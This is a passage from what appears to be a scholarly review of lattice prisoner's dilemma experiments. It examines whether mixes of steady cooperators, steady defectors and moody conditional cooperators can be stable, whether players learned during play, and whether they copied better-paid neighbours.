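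However, this result then depends on where a few people were placed. An average of 1.33 among nine players amounts to six pairs of adjacent cooperators. A single two-by-two block of four people contains six such pairs, so the other five could have had no steady cooperator next to them. In that case, the average would hide a big difference between four people who did well and five who did badly. Grujić and colleagues themselves say it would be bold to speak of clustering with so few cooperators. The average for such a small group would also be a poor guide to what steady cooperators would earn in another session.

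The team's method of defining the types may have helped to produce both the cluster and the equal earnings. The team sorted players by what they did during the run, after their neighbours had already influenced them. A player who started out cooperating had good reason to continue if the neighbours cooperated too, and could finish the run as a well-paid steady cooperator. Among defectors, the same player would probably have given up and been classed as a conditional cooperator or even a steady defector, so the cooperators' average would leave out these failed attempts.

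Three people were steady cooperators in the first run, three in the control that followed it, and nine in the second run. So at least six of the nine had not been steady cooperators in the first run, and at least six had not been in the control. Most of them seem to have started cooperating steadily after they got their new neighbours. Comparing their earnings with the defectors' shows how well cooperation paid for the people who kept it up, which is probably better than it would have paid for a player who decided in advance to cooperate in every round.

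## Whether the mix of types could be an equilibrium

In the second Madrid run, steady cooperators may well have earned about as much as steady defectors. Grujić and colleagues thought that equal earnings could help explain why the types coexisted. Their argument has three steps:

1. The types earn the same on average.
2. So no player would gain by switching to another type.
3. So the mix of types is stable.

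They write only that equal earnings suggest the mix can be "evolutionarily stable". The term normally means that when nearly everyone plays a strategy, a small minority playing anything else dies out. Equal earnings alone do not guarantee this.

### From equal earnings to a stable mix

Two types can earn the same on average even though a player of one type would gain by switching to the other, because a player who switches keeps the same neighbours. Suppose a steady cooperator has 2.5 cooperating neighbours in a typical round and a steady defector has 1.75. With the Madrid payoffs, both earn 17.5 cents. If the cooperator switched to defection, they would at first earn 25 cents from the same neighbours. Under the rule fitted to the second run, the neighbours would then become about 11% less cooperative, but the player would still earn about 22 cents.

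For the two types to earn the same, cooperators must have more cooperative neighbours than defectors do. Equal earnings then mean that nobody gains by switching only if those neighbours are responding to the cooperator's own cooperation, because a cooperator who switched would lose that benefit. If the cooperator just happens to have a good position, defecting there would earn even more. In Madrid, the clustering of a few steady cooperators seems to have mattered more than reciprocity.

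*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) uses replicator dynamics to explain how a mix of types can be a Nash equilibrium, where no one gains by switching, without being stable. The types' shares stop changing at a rest point, where all the types present earn the same. A rest point is stable only if small disturbances stay small. Every stable rest point is also a Nash equilibrium.

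Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 0.55 and a loss earns −1. When a third of the population plays each strategy, everyone earns the same. But if rock becomes slightly more common, paper earns more and spreads, then scissors does, then rock again, and the swings keep growing. Eventually almost everyone plays the same strategy until the one that beats it takes over.

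Stability also depends on how people change their behaviour. Unequal earnings will shift the mix if people switch to whatever earns more, but if they ignore earnings, the mix can last even when one type earns much less than the others. In Madrid the mix changed, with steady players becoming much more common in the second run.

### Three strategies in pairs

In 2012, Grujić and colleagues built a model to test whether reciprocity could sustain such a mix of types. In the model, players meet in random groups, so no type has better neighbours by luck. The researchers were modelling the much longer history over which such strategies might have spread, rather than the Madrid session, in which they believed no learning had taken place.

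The model has three strategies. Steady cooperators cooperate with probability p, and steady defectors defect with the same probability. Moody conditional cooperators cooperate with probability q after defecting and with a probability between p₀ and p₁ after cooperating, depending on what the others did. For an example with pairs of players, the researchers chose p = 0.83, q = 0.20, p₀ = 0.40 and p₁ = 0.80, which they considered representative of the two Madrid runs.

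A round between two players has four possible outcomes: both cooperate, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Each strategy depends on at most the previous round, so the outcome of one round determines the probabilities for the next, which makes the game a Markov chain. Over many rounds, the share of rounds with each outcome settles at a fixed value, however the game began.

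For example, suppose a moody player's partner is a steady cooperator. The moody player cooperates with probability 0.17 × 0.40 + 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.73 after cooperating and 0.20 after defecting. In the long run, the moody player cooperates in 0.20 / (1 − 0.73 + 0.20) of rounds, or 43%. With a steady defector as the partner, the figure is 27%. Two moody players each cooperate 32% of the time. With the Madrid payoffs, these rates produce the following average earnings, in cents per round.

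| | With a steady cooperator | With a steady defector | With a moody player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady cooperator earns | 6.23 | 1.28 | 3.21 |
| A steady defector earns | 7.88 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| A moody player earns | 7.24 | 1.56 | 2.77 |

Defecting earns the most against steady cooperators and steady defectors, but cooperating earns the most with moody players, because they reciprocate. Cooperators can therefore keep up with defectors only when there are enough moody players.

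In replicator dynamics, a type's share x changes at the rate x(W − W̄), where W is the type's average earnings and W̄ is the population's. The shares stop changing at about 11% cooperators, 39% defectors and 50% moody players, where all three types earn 2.79 cents a round. This mix is stable, but so is a population made up only of defectors. The starting shares determine which of the two the population reaches. If there are no cooperators, for instance, defectors take over once they make up more than 77% of the population.

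The stable mix is close to that of Madrid's second run, which had 5% steady cooperators, 41% steady defectors and 54% moody conditional cooperators. It is less like the first run's mix of 2%, 24% and 74%. But the match depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the model, as the researchers acknowledge. If steady players kept to their habit 90% of the time instead of 83%, the model's mix would shift to about 4% steady cooperators, 65% steady defectors and 31% moody conditional cooperators. Nearly half of the steady defectors in the second run never cooperated at all, so 83% is too low for many of them.

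### Why the fitted rules gave no such mix

Using the rules fitted to the two Madrid runs, the researchers found that no mix of all three types could last, even in pairs. Each type's expected earnings with a moody partner, again in cents per round, show why.

| | First-run rule | Second-run rule | Representative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cooperator | 2.84 | 4.66 | 3.21 |
| Steady defector | 3.11 | 2.62 | 2.59 |
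| Moody player | 3.04 | 4.96 | 2.77 |

In the first run, moody players hardly responded to their partners. They would cooperate 38% of the time with a steady cooperator and 33% of the time with a steady defector, a difference too small to reward cooperation. Defectors earn the most with every type of partner, so they take over the population.

In the second run, the response was so strong that two moody players would cooperate with each other about two thirds of the time. Each would earn more than a steady cooperator earns with a moody player, so cooperators cannot spread among moody players. Moody players take over unless almost everyone starts as a defector.

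The representative rule gives coexistence because it lies between these two cases. Averaging the two fitted rules also gives a lasting mix, of about 10% cooperators, 38% defectors and 52% moody players, so coexistence did not require an especially lucky choice of numbers. But no group in Madrid followed the average rule. The same 169 people followed one fitted rule in the first run and the other in the second, and neither rule could have sustained the mix.

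### Larger groups

Each player in the Madrid experiment had eight neighbours, making a group of nine, so Grujić and colleagues repeated the pairwise calculation for larger groups. They looked for any parameters that would let all three types coexist.

| Group size | Parameters that gave coexistence | How easily it arose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | p = 0.83, q = 0.20, p₀ = 0.40, p₁ = 0.80 | Over a wide range of values |
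| 3 | p = 0.90 to 0.95, q = 0.10, p₀ = 0.20, p₁ = 0.95 | Over a smaller range |
| 4 | p = 0.95, q = 0.20, p₀ = 0.30, p₁ = 0.95 to 0.98 | Over a very narrow range |
| 5 | None found | |
| Infinite | None possible | |

The researchers call the values for groups of three reasonably close to the experimental ones, which is generous, because q and p₀ are only about half as large as in Madrid. In groups of four, changing p₁ by about 1% noticeably changed the mix of types, and more starting points led to universal defection than to coexistence. Replacing moody players with plain conditional cooperators changed the numbers but not the overall result.

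In a very large group, a short calculation rules out coexistence. One player makes no difference to the overall level of cooperation, κ, so steady cooperators and steady defectors face the same κ. A cooperator's average earnings from each other player are

W_C = p[κR + (1 − κ)S] + (1 − p)[κT + (1 − κ)P]

A defector's earnings, W_D, are the same with p and 1 − p swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

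W_D − W_C = (2p − 1)[κ(T − R) + (1 − κ)(P − S)]

Steady players keep to their habit more than half the time, so 2p − 1 is positive. In a prisoner's dilemma T exceeds R, and P is at least as large as S even in the weak version. Defectors therefore earn more than cooperators whenever anyone cooperates, whatever the mix of types. All three types would have to earn the same to coexist, so no mix of all three can be an equilibrium.

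With the Madrid payoffs, 20% cooperation and p = 0.83, a defector earns 0.17 × 0.2 × 7 + 0.83 × 0.2 × 10, or about 1.90 cents per neighbour. A cooperator earns 0.83 × 0.2 × 7 + 0.17 × 0.2 × 10, or about 1.50 cents. The defector earns over a quarter more than the cooperator.

To close that gap, a cooperator's partners would have to cooperate about 26% more often than a defector's. In pairs, the representative moody player far exceeds this difference, cooperating 43% of the time with a cooperator and 27% with a defector. But in a group of nine, each player is only one of the eight people a moody player responds to, and in a huge group a single player's cooperation does not change what anyone else does. Moody players in a group also cannot single out a defector, a limit on reciprocity that both *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* and *Perceptual Rationality*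 (2025) point out.

Grujić and colleagues did not calculate the case of nine players. They found no coexistence with five players, where the outcome already resembled that of an infinite group, and reasonably inferred, without proving it, that coexistence also fails with nine.

A different model supports the general trend. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, simulated a finite population whose members imitated players with higher payoffs and occasionally tried new strategies at random. Generous strategies, which always cooperate after everyone else has and sometimes forgive defections, were most common only in groups of fewer than six, and selfish strategies won in larger groups. For the particular generous strategy they used, a lone defector earns more than everyone else in groups of more than six.

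The 2012 paper ends more hopefully, noting that moody players can take over even a very large group for some parameters. But its equations show that they can do so only by cooperating less often than the steady defectors, who cooperate 17% of the time when p is 0.83. This is because whoever cooperates least in a very large group earns the most. Under the rules fitted in Madrid, moody players would cooperate too often to take over.

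### Ways to rescue the equilibrium

Grujić and colleagues concluded that replicator dynamics could not explain the mix seen in Madrid, and suggested several reasons why it might exist anyway.

Their most obvious suggestion is that strategies spread in some other way. But under any process in which higher-earning types always gain on lower-earning ones, defectors will gain on cooperators in a very large group. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) tested a range of alternatives in simulations where each player had a personal version of the moody rule. When players copied one another's rules, usually only one rule survived, and which one varied from run to run. When players calculated the best response to their neighbours' last actions, everyone ended up defecting. Only reinforcement learning, which ignores what others earn,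 gave results like those of the experiments. The suggestion is therefore plausible only for processes that do not compare one type's earnings with another's, and for those processes it is irrelevant whether the types earn the same.

The laboratory games were long enough for the long-run averages to apply. When a moody player meets a steady cooperator under the representative rule, the influence of the first move shrinks by about half each round and is practically gone after ten. Game length would matter only if people had acquired their strategies in encounters lasting a few rounds.

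The researchers also suggested that people may treat a large group as a single "average" opponent and so behave as they do in pairs, where the types can coexist. The Madrid team's later experiment with small groups is evidence against this, because cooperation recovered in pairs but not in groups of three, four or five. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) found that people cooperated less in larger groups even when they played a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma only once. People evidently notice group size, although they may not distinguish much between three people and five.

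Even if people did play this way, their earnings would come from the real group of nine, where defecting earns more. The strategies would have to have spread among people playing in pairs and then carried over to the lattice out of habit. The mix would then be an equilibrium of everyday life rather than of the Madrid game, so equal earnings in Madrid would not be evidence for it.

Finally, the model gives all conditional cooperators the same rule, but they were simply the players who fitted no other type. They very likely differed, perhaps a lot. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows in simulations that such differences can matter. The simulations mixed players who followed a fixed threshold with players who learned from experience. The fixed-threshold players raised cooperation if their threshold was low and reduced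 it otherwise.

However, variety cannot make coexistence possible in a very large group. The difference between W_D and W_C depends on how much cooperation there is overall, not on who cooperates, so defectors earn more than cooperators however many kinds of conditional cooperator there are. Variety might still allow coexistence in a group of nine, but the researchers left that calculation for later work. In Cimini and Sánchez's simulations, copying usually wiped out the initial variety. This counts against coexistence, but not decisively, because players who only copy can never bring back a rule that has disappeared.

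### The same mix on different networks

The 2012 model assumes random groups, while people in Madrid had fixed neighbours. Grujić and colleagues thought this simplification reasonable because the lattice had made so little difference to cooperation. Simulations in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* seem to support them. The simulations had 10,000 players, each keeping one of the three types throughout, on a lattice, a random network and a network with a few highly connected hubs. For any given mix of types, cooperation settled at the same level on every network, and also when everyone could meet everyone.

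The level follows from two equations. Steady cooperators cooperated 80% of the time and steady defectors 20%, so if the moody players cooperate at rate m, overall cooperation is

c = 0.8 × (share of cooperators) + 0.2 × (share of defectors) + m × (share of moody players)

The moody rule, with values based on the Madrid data, gives

m = (0.38 + 0.62c)m + (0.15 − 0.10c)(1 − m)

The first term covers moody players who had just cooperated, and the second covers those who had just defected. With the shares from the second Madrid run, the solution is 24% cooperation, close to the roughly 20% at which the experiment settled. The network does not appear in the equation because moody players respond only to the fraction of their neighbours who cooperate, and that fraction is about the same on average everywhere.

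Earnings also had no role in the simulations. The simulated players never changed type, however little they earned, so the simulations show what a given mix of types leads to but cannot show whether that mix would last.

The lattice can't be ignored when asking which mix of types would last, because it affected how earnings were distributed. Over 10,000 rounds, players' average earnings clustered around separate values that depended on how many neighbours of each type they had. A player surrounded by steady defectors earned little, while another of the same type with better neighbours earned much more. If people copy those who earn more, such differences could decide which types survive, even though they leave the level of cooperation unchanged. A mix that cannot last in random groups might therefore last on a lattice.

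### Letting the types compete on a lattice

Conditional cooperators have better prospects in theoretical work on lattices, though they do not always coexist with the other types. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012) simulates conditional cooperators who contribute only when enough others like them are in the group. They trap defectors in isolated pockets where there is nothing to exploit, and the defectors can die out.

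Vilone, Realpe-Gómez and Andrighetto (2021), in *Evolutionary advantages of turning points in human cooperative behaviour*, modelled the Madrid game more closely. Their simulated players had eight neighbours and the Madrid payoffs, and kept their type for 100 rounds. Each player then picked a random neighbour and copied its type if it had earned more in total, and a new game of 100 rounds began. People in the experiments did not seem to respond to their neighbours' earnings, but the researchers argue that copying could still describe slow change over many games.

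The outcome depended on how much each cooperating neighbour raised a moody player's chance of cooperating again. Moody players cooperated with probability 0.2 after defecting. After cooperating, they did so with probability 0.4 plus a fixed amount per cooperating neighbour, up to a maximum of 1. The researchers put the measured amount in Madrid's second run at about 0.085. In the simulations, there was a turning point at about 0.09:

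- Below the turning point, moody players and defectors coexisted, with fairly low cooperation.
- At the turning point, moody players took over almost completely and nearly always cooperated.
- Above it, moody players were too trusting, and defectors exploited them and spread.

In another test, Vilone and colleagues started with only moody players and then turned 5% of them into defectors. The moody players eliminated some of the defectors when the amount was 0.05 and most of them when it was 0.09, but died out when it was 0.15. When everyone was connected to everyone else, rather than only to their neighbours on the lattice, the defectors won.

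This is the best theoretical support for a lasting mix on a lattice, but only for a mix of two types. Steady cooperators died out every time, whereas the Madrid team's argument was meant to explain their presence too.

Vilone and colleagues suggest that people play close to the turning point because it protects them against free riders, but the evidence for this is thin. Their formula places the turning point at (1 − 0.4)/8 = 0.075, below the measured value, while their simulations place it above. The measured value comes only from the second run and depends on neighbourhoods with many cooperators, which were rare in Madrid. In the first run, the same people raised their chance of cooperating by only about 0.02 per cooperating neighbour, far from the turning point.

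## Whether players changed their behaviour as they played

In their 2012 model, Grujić and colleagues left out any change in players' behaviour during the Madrid session, saying that the original experiment had shown "there is no learning". In the original paper, however, they report that players followed nearly the same rule throughout a run but had learned something by the start of the second run. Whether the two papers conflict depends on what counts as learning.

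### Four meanings of learning

People in this debate use the word for at least four kinds of change:

- **A player's rule changes during a game.** In the same situation, the player cooperates with a different probability than before.
- **A player's rule changes between games.** The player may follow one rule throughout the first game and another throughout the next.
- **A player moves from one type to another**, for example from conditional cooperation to steady defection.
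- **A player comes to understand the game better**, for example by noticing that defecting never pays less than cooperating. This may or may not affect what the player does.

A player's actions, the rule behind them and the player's understanding of the game can each change without the others. A player using grim retaliation may cooperate for 20 rounds and then defect for good, while following the same rule throughout. Another player may realise in round 5 that defection pays more but keep cooperating out of generosity.

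Players might learn by copying better-paid neighbours or by responding to their own earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts found evidence of such copying in Brussels, but the joint comparison of the three lattice experiments found none.

### Cooperation can fall without learning

Cooperation declines under a fixed rule whenever a game starts with more cooperation than the rule can sustain. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* includes a simulated example that starts at 59% cooperation, close to where Madrid's first run began. About 5% of the simulated players are steady cooperators, who cooperate two thirds of the time, and 59% are steady defectors, who cooperate one third of the time. The other 36% are moody, and all of them cooperate in the first round.

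If c is the overall level of cooperation in one round, a moody player who cooperated in that round cooperates again with probability 0.345 + 0.64c, and one who defected cooperates next with probability 0.224 − 0.072c. In the second round, 72% of the moody players therefore cooperate, and overall cooperation falls to 49%. It then falls to 42%, 38%, 36% and 35%, and settles at 34%, without any player having learned anything.

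However, almost all of this fall takes place within five rounds, because a cooperative start soon stops affecting players who remember only one round. In Madrid's first run, cooperation went on falling for about 25 rounds. A fixed rule of this kind can explain why cooperation fell, but not why it took so long, although the Madrid team thought that their model of identical players could explain how cooperation changed over time. The slow fall does not prove that people changed their rules, because some may have followed more patient ones, such as tolerating many defections before they stopped cooperating.

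### Early and late rounds in Madrid

The main evidence against learning is a comparison of the first 20 and last 20 rounds of each Madrid run. Grujić and colleagues used it to test two other explanations for the moody pattern. One was that players followed a noisy form of grim retaliation, in which those who had given up on their neighbours still cooperated at random about 20% of the time. The other was that players began as conditional cooperators and gradually learned to defect.

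In both cases, the tendency to keep cooperating would be left over from the early rounds. By the last 20 rounds, most cooperation would be random, so players who had just cooperated would be much less likely to cooperate again than they were at the start.

The team found only one small change in players' behaviour as they played. In the second run, players' likelihood of cooperating did not change significantly, whether they had just cooperated or defected. In the first, players remained as likely to cooperate after cooperating but became less likely to cooperate after defecting, ending at about the level seen in the second run. The team concluded that, apart from this effect, the comparison ruled out both explanations.

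The comparison is strong evidence against everyone being a noisy grim player, because the two lines would then have merged. It is weaker evidence against gradual learning to defect, because the line after cooperation includes only people who have just cooperated, so anyone who gives up cooperating drops out of it.

Suppose 100 players cooperate 47% of the time after cooperating and 26% of the time after defecting. In the long run, they cooperate in 33% of rounds. If 20 of them then stop cooperating, the chance of cooperating after cooperating is still 47%, because only the other 80 players still cooperate. The chance of cooperating after defecting falls to 19%, and overall cooperation falls to 26%.

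This is the pattern in Madrid's first run, where the line after cooperation held steady and the line after defection fell. Perhaps everyone became a little less willing to return to cooperation, or perhaps some people stopped cooperating while the others carried on as before. The pooled lines don't show which happened, but either way players were in some sense learning to defect.

The effect is also larger than it sounds, because most players defected in most rounds and so made most of their choices after their own defections. If the chance of cooperating again after cooperating stayed at 47%, lowering the chance of cooperating after defecting from 26% to 21% would reduce long-run cooperation from 33% to 28%.

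The second run is better evidence of stable behaviour, because the line after defection would have fallen if many people had given up during it. But the test still had little power to detect changes in cooperative neighbourhoods. The team had too little data to compare individual rounds, so it used blocks of 20. Each block contains about 3,400 choices, but at 20% cooperation only about 700 of them came after the player had cooperated. Perhaps 40 of those were made by players with four or more cooperating neighbours. A rate of 50% based on 40 choices has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if the choices are independent, so a change of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Averaging over 20 rounds would also hide much of any change in the first few.

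### What changed between the Madrid runs

Grujić and colleagues say that players learned between the two runs. Cooperation began at 32% in the second run, compared with more than 50% in the first, and stopped declining sooner. Players who had just cooperated also seemed to respond more strongly to their neighbours, since each extra cooperating neighbour raised their chance of cooperating again by 8 percentage points instead of 2. The team argued that the players' new positions on the lattice could not explain these differences, and that players had settled on a better-defined strategy. The share of steady cooperators and defectors also rose, from 26% to 46%.

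The sharper rule is the least certain of these changes. Six people cooperated in every round of the second run, and steady cooperators tended to be next to each other, so these six probably had a large influence on the part of the line where many neighbours cooperated. They could have made the line steeper without anyone responding more strongly to their neighbours. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the team also plotted the conditional cooperators separately and saw the moody pattern more clearly in the second run.

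Many players who had cooperated at the start of the first run did not do so at the start of the second, so the lower starting level was not due to just a few people. But when players got fixed neighbours again, cooperation rose by roughly a third of the amount it had fallen in the first run. This would be hard to explain if everyone had simply learned that defection pays more.

Researchers call such a recovery the restart effect. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* describes a similar pattern of decline and restart outside the laboratory, in group lending, where borrowers share responsibility for repaying loans. The paper argues that increasingly rational or strategic behaviour cannot be the main cause there, and suggests that predictable changes in people's psychological states may matter more than researchers have recognised. The stakes and timescale were very different from those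 in Madrid, but the result makes it more plausible that cooperation can fall and recover without people learning that defection pays.

The 2012 paper's statement that there was no learning is defensible if it means that players kept roughly the same rule within each run, although the first run is a partial exception. It cannot mean that nothing changed over the whole session, because the paper uses a different fitted rule for each run. Some of the change may have happened during the 60 control rounds between the two runs with fixed neighbours, but the comparison of early and late rounds does not include those control rounds.

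### The drift to defection in Zaragoza

Behaviour changed more clearly in Zaragoza. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues argue that a fixed mix of player types could produce the quick early drop in cooperation but not the slow decline from about 40% to 30% that followed.

The rule they fitted to the lattice supports this. If every pupil followed it and had an average neighbourhood, cooperation would fall from 60% to 42% in one round and 38% in the next, and then settle at 37%. For cooperation to fall further, to 30%, at least some pupils would have to change their behaviour.

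The team also tracked individual pupils and found that the number who never or rarely cooperated increased over successive blocks of ten rounds. For each round, the researchers calculated the share of pupils whose cooperation rate over the previous ten rounds was below a threshold. This share rose over time on both networks for every threshold they tried, from 0 to 40%. The trend was clearer with fixed neighbours than in the control treatment.

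This is partly another way of describing the decline. When average cooperation falls, more pupils will usually be below any given threshold, even if everyone has just become slightly less cooperative and nobody has switched type. The result is therefore good evidence that behaviour changed, but weaker evidence that pupils moved from one distinct type to another. The computer's automatic moves do not explain the decline, because when it played for a slow pupil, it switched the pupil's action 10% of the time in either direction, which would push cooperation towards 50%.

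Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues explain the drift in two ways. They say in one passage that players tended to learn that they should defect, and suggest in another that moody conditional cooperators were turning into defectors in "a generalized form of a grim strategy". Only the first explanation involves a change of rule, because a player with a grim strategy follows the same rule from the start, which is to cooperate until others have defected too much and then defect.

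Giving the pupils new fixed neighbours would have helped to separate the two explanations. Pupils who had learned that defecting earned more would probably defect from the first round, while grim players would start by cooperating with their new neighbours. But the only other game in Zaragoza was the control treatment, where cooperation was low from the start. That could be because pupils had learned to defect, or because they had little reason to cooperate with neighbours who kept changing. Madrid's second run comes closer to this test, and its result was mixed. Some players tried cooperating again, but fewer than the first time.

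### Fewer attempts to restart cooperation in the Plön experiment

Traulsen and colleagues also concluded that students' behaviour changed during the 25 rounds of the Plön experiment. Their evidence was that the share of choices that differed from what the best-paid neighbour had done fell by about 4% of its value each round.

The fall of 4% a round in choices that imitation could not explain is mostly the decline in cooperation measured differently, and a decline in cooperation does not by itself show learning. When Grujić and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that defection was almost always the best-paid action nearby, so any student who defected appeared to be imitating. The share of unexplained choices was therefore almost the same as the share of cooperative choices, and both ended at about 15%.

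The reanalysis also contains better evidence, a measure of how often students switched actions after all four of their neighbours had done the same as they had. These switches became less common over time, though they never became rare. A fall in the neighbours' cooperation cannot explain the change, because the comparison keeps the neighbours' behaviour the same.

In the groups with fixed neighbours, Traulsen and colleagues counted about 1,400 cases of a defector surrounded by defectors and only 45 of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. The trend therefore comes almost entirely from defectors, who switched to cooperation 25% of the time on average. Over time, they became less likely to try cooperating when nobody around them did. Players in Madrid's first run also became less likely to cooperate after defecting. In both experiments, it is unclear whether everyone became less willing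 to try or some people stopped trying.

### What decision times add

Gallotti and Grujić (2019), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, examined how long the Madrid players took to make each choice. They used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence that ends when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. Three of its parameters matter most here:

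- **Drift (v)** is the average direction and speed at which the evidence builds up. A positive drift favours cooperation and a negative one favours defection.
- **The threshold (a)** is how much evidence a person needs before deciding, which the researchers interpret as caution.
- **The starting bias (z)** is the person's leaning before considering any evidence. A value of 0.5 is neutral, and higher values favour cooperation.

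A fourth parameter accounts for the time people take to notice that a round has started and click a button. With no starting bias, the probability of cooperating is 1 / (1 + exp(−av)). It is 50% when the drift is zero and falls as the drift becomes more negative.

The drift was about zero in the first round, when players knew nothing about how the others would behave, and then turned increasingly towards defection. Caution rose briefly, then fell from about round 5. The starting bias began at about 0.55, slightly in favour of cooperation. It declined during each of the three parts of the session but returned to roughly its original value after each pause. By about round 20, drift accounted for more than 80% of the combined influence of drift and bias on cooperation.

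Gallotti and Grujić describe this as a learning process in which deliberation takes over from an intuitive tendency to cooperate. Their finding need not contradict the earlier statement, co-written by Grujić, that there was no learning in the same session, because the model leaves out what players and their neighbours did in the previous round. A moody player with a fixed rule would also lean more towards defection as the neighbours cooperated less, so the growing drift does not show that anyone's rule changed.

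A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Gallotti and Grujić had 18 people in Brussels play 100 rounds in fixed pairs, and the players drifted towards cooperation until it was almost universal. They conclude that players' experience gave them reason to cooperate among cooperators and to defect among defectors. A conditional cooperator would behave that way without changing their rule.

The changes in caution are better evidence that players learned something. In the formula, the probability of cooperating depends on the threshold a multiplied by the drift v, so people can make the same choices with less evidence if it builds up faster. For example, a threshold of 5 with a drift of −0.28 gives 20% cooperation, and so does a threshold of 4 with a drift of −0.35. The Madrid players had a stronger drift and lower caution in the second run than in the first, while cooperation settled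 at about the same level. They apparently became more practised at the decision, which cooperation rates alone would not reveal. This need not mean that they understood the payoffs better, since people tend to speed up at any repetitive task.

The starting bias recovered before the second run, which fits the rise in cooperation at the start of that run but cannot explain it alone. The bias also recovered before the control treatment, where cooperation did not rise. The drift towards defection was strongest in the control treatment, so a slight initial bias towards cooperation made little difference.

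### Asking for the rule in every round

All these analyses infer people's rules from their choices. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, instead asked 134 students in Trento to state their rule in each of ten rounds. The students played in pairs, with a new random partner each round. Each had 100 tokens and could give the partner 0, 50 or 100, and the partner received triple the amount. One player moved first, and the other responded. Before learning their role, students chose what they would give as first mover and how they would respond to each possible gift as second mover.

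In the first round, 67% of the students were conditional cooperators and 22% gave nothing regardless of what the first mover did. Only 26% of students kept the same rule for all ten rounds. The table shows how many students used the same kind of rule in the first round as they used most often in the last five.

| Rule in the first round | Students | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Always give nothing | 35 | 77% |
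| Match the first mover exactly | 54 | 30% |
| Give more when the first mover gives more, without matching exactly | 33 | 48% |

Many conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, while hardly anyone changed in the opposite direction.

Andreozzi and colleagues also asked students what they expected their partners to do, because students might have stated less generous rules after coming to expect less from others. Expectations mattered, but even after allowing for them, the odds that a student would state a conditionally cooperative rule fell by about 16% each round. The rules themselves therefore seem to have changed, not just the students' expectations.

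In half the sessions, first movers also saw their partner's complete rule after the round. This made no significant difference to the decline in cooperation, though it should have sped it up if students were giving up because they discovered that others were selfish. Andreozzi and colleagues take this as a sign that students were mostly learning about the game, for instance that reciprocating brought them no benefit when they would soon have another partner. They acknowledge that, with only about 22 students in a session, some may instead have cooperated early because they might meet the same people again, and stopped as the end approached.

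Earlier studies had found conditional cooperation to be more stable, but Andreozzi and colleagues point out that totals can be stable even when individuals change a lot. In one study that tested people three times over five months, the overall mix of types hardly changed, yet nearly half the participants changed type at least once. Madrid's pooled lines could likewise stay the same while individual players change in opposite directions.

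The Trento results do not show how fast people would change on a lattice, because the students had a new partner every round and could stop reciprocating without losing anyone's future cooperation. The students also stated how they would respond to a partner's move, but not how their own last action affected their choice, so the experiment does not show whether the moody part of the rule changes with experience.

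## Whether players copied neighbours who earned more

Players may change what they do by copying someone who earned more, as most simulations of cooperation on a lattice assume. In Nowak and May's model, copying makes clusters of cooperators grow, and according to *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, models based on imitation give very different results on different networks. Copying would also make the mix of player types depend on earnings. People who cooperated less earned more in all three lattice experiments, so copying high earners should have spread defection.

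The three experiments tested for two rules, imitate-the-best and the Fermi rule, in which a player copies a neighbour's last action. These tests would miss slower kinds of copying, such as watching a neighbour do well for ten rounds and then deciding to defect for good.

### Imitation and random choice in Plön

Traulsen and colleagues first tested imitate-the-best on 5,760 decisions to keep or change an action, made in the 15 groups with fixed neighbours. At the start, 62% of decisions matched the rule's predictions, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The researchers modelled the other 38% as random exploration, the rate of which fell by about 4% of its value each round.

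A random choice between two actions matches the prediction half the time, so under the model, the share of random choices is twice the share that miss. At the start, 38% of choices missed, which implies that the students were experimenting by choosing at random 76% of the time and imitating 24% of the time. By round 25, about 15% missed, which implies that they were choosing at random about 30% of the time and imitating about 70%.

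Simulations with these numbers reproduced the decline in cooperation well. They also gave almost the same cooperation with fixed and with reshuffled neighbours, because so many random choices broke up any clusters. But this match is weak evidence that players imitated their neighbours. Grujić and colleagues point out in their reanalysis of the Plön data that the highest-earning neighbour in these simulations is almost always a defector, so nearly all the cooperation comes from random choices. Traulsen and colleagues had estimated the rate of those choices from the same students. Players who defected more and more often without looking at anyone's earnings would have produced the same decline.

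The students also switched when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, which a player who only copied neighbours would never do. Defectors in this position switched to cooperation a quarter of the time. Cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, though this figure has a standard error of 7 points because there were so few cases.

Traulsen and colleagues then tested the Fermi rule, which allows for imperfect copying. They could not know which neighbour a student had in mind, so they used the best-paid neighbour who had taken the other action. If that neighbour earned Δπ more than the player, the rule gives the probability of switching as

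p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔπ))

Here β is the inverse of the noise K, so earnings matter more when β is higher. With earnings in euros, the best fit was β = 1.20 ± 0.25. At that value, a student would switch 35% of the time if the neighbour had earned 50 cents less, 65% if the neighbour had earned 50 cents more, and 77% if the neighbour had earned €1 more. Using the average earnings of the neighbours who had taken the other action, instead of those of the best-paid neighbour, gave nearly the same β, 1.15 ± 0.23.

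However, cooperators and defectors did not follow the same curve. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two groups separately. On the fitted curves, a cooperator who had earned exactly as much as the neighbour would switch 53% of the time, and a defector only 31% of the time. If players had only compared earnings, these rates would be the same, so the player's own last action mattered too, as it does in moody conditional cooperation.

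### How much matching chance would produce

The Madrid team also counted how often players did what the best earner in their neighbourhood had just done. They used the shuffling test again to find out how much of this was chance. Grujić gives the results in her thesis.

| | Actions matching the best earner's | Average after shuffling | Standard deviation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 71.49% | 71.45% | 0.14 points |
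| Second run | 76.87% | 76.78% | 0.13 points |

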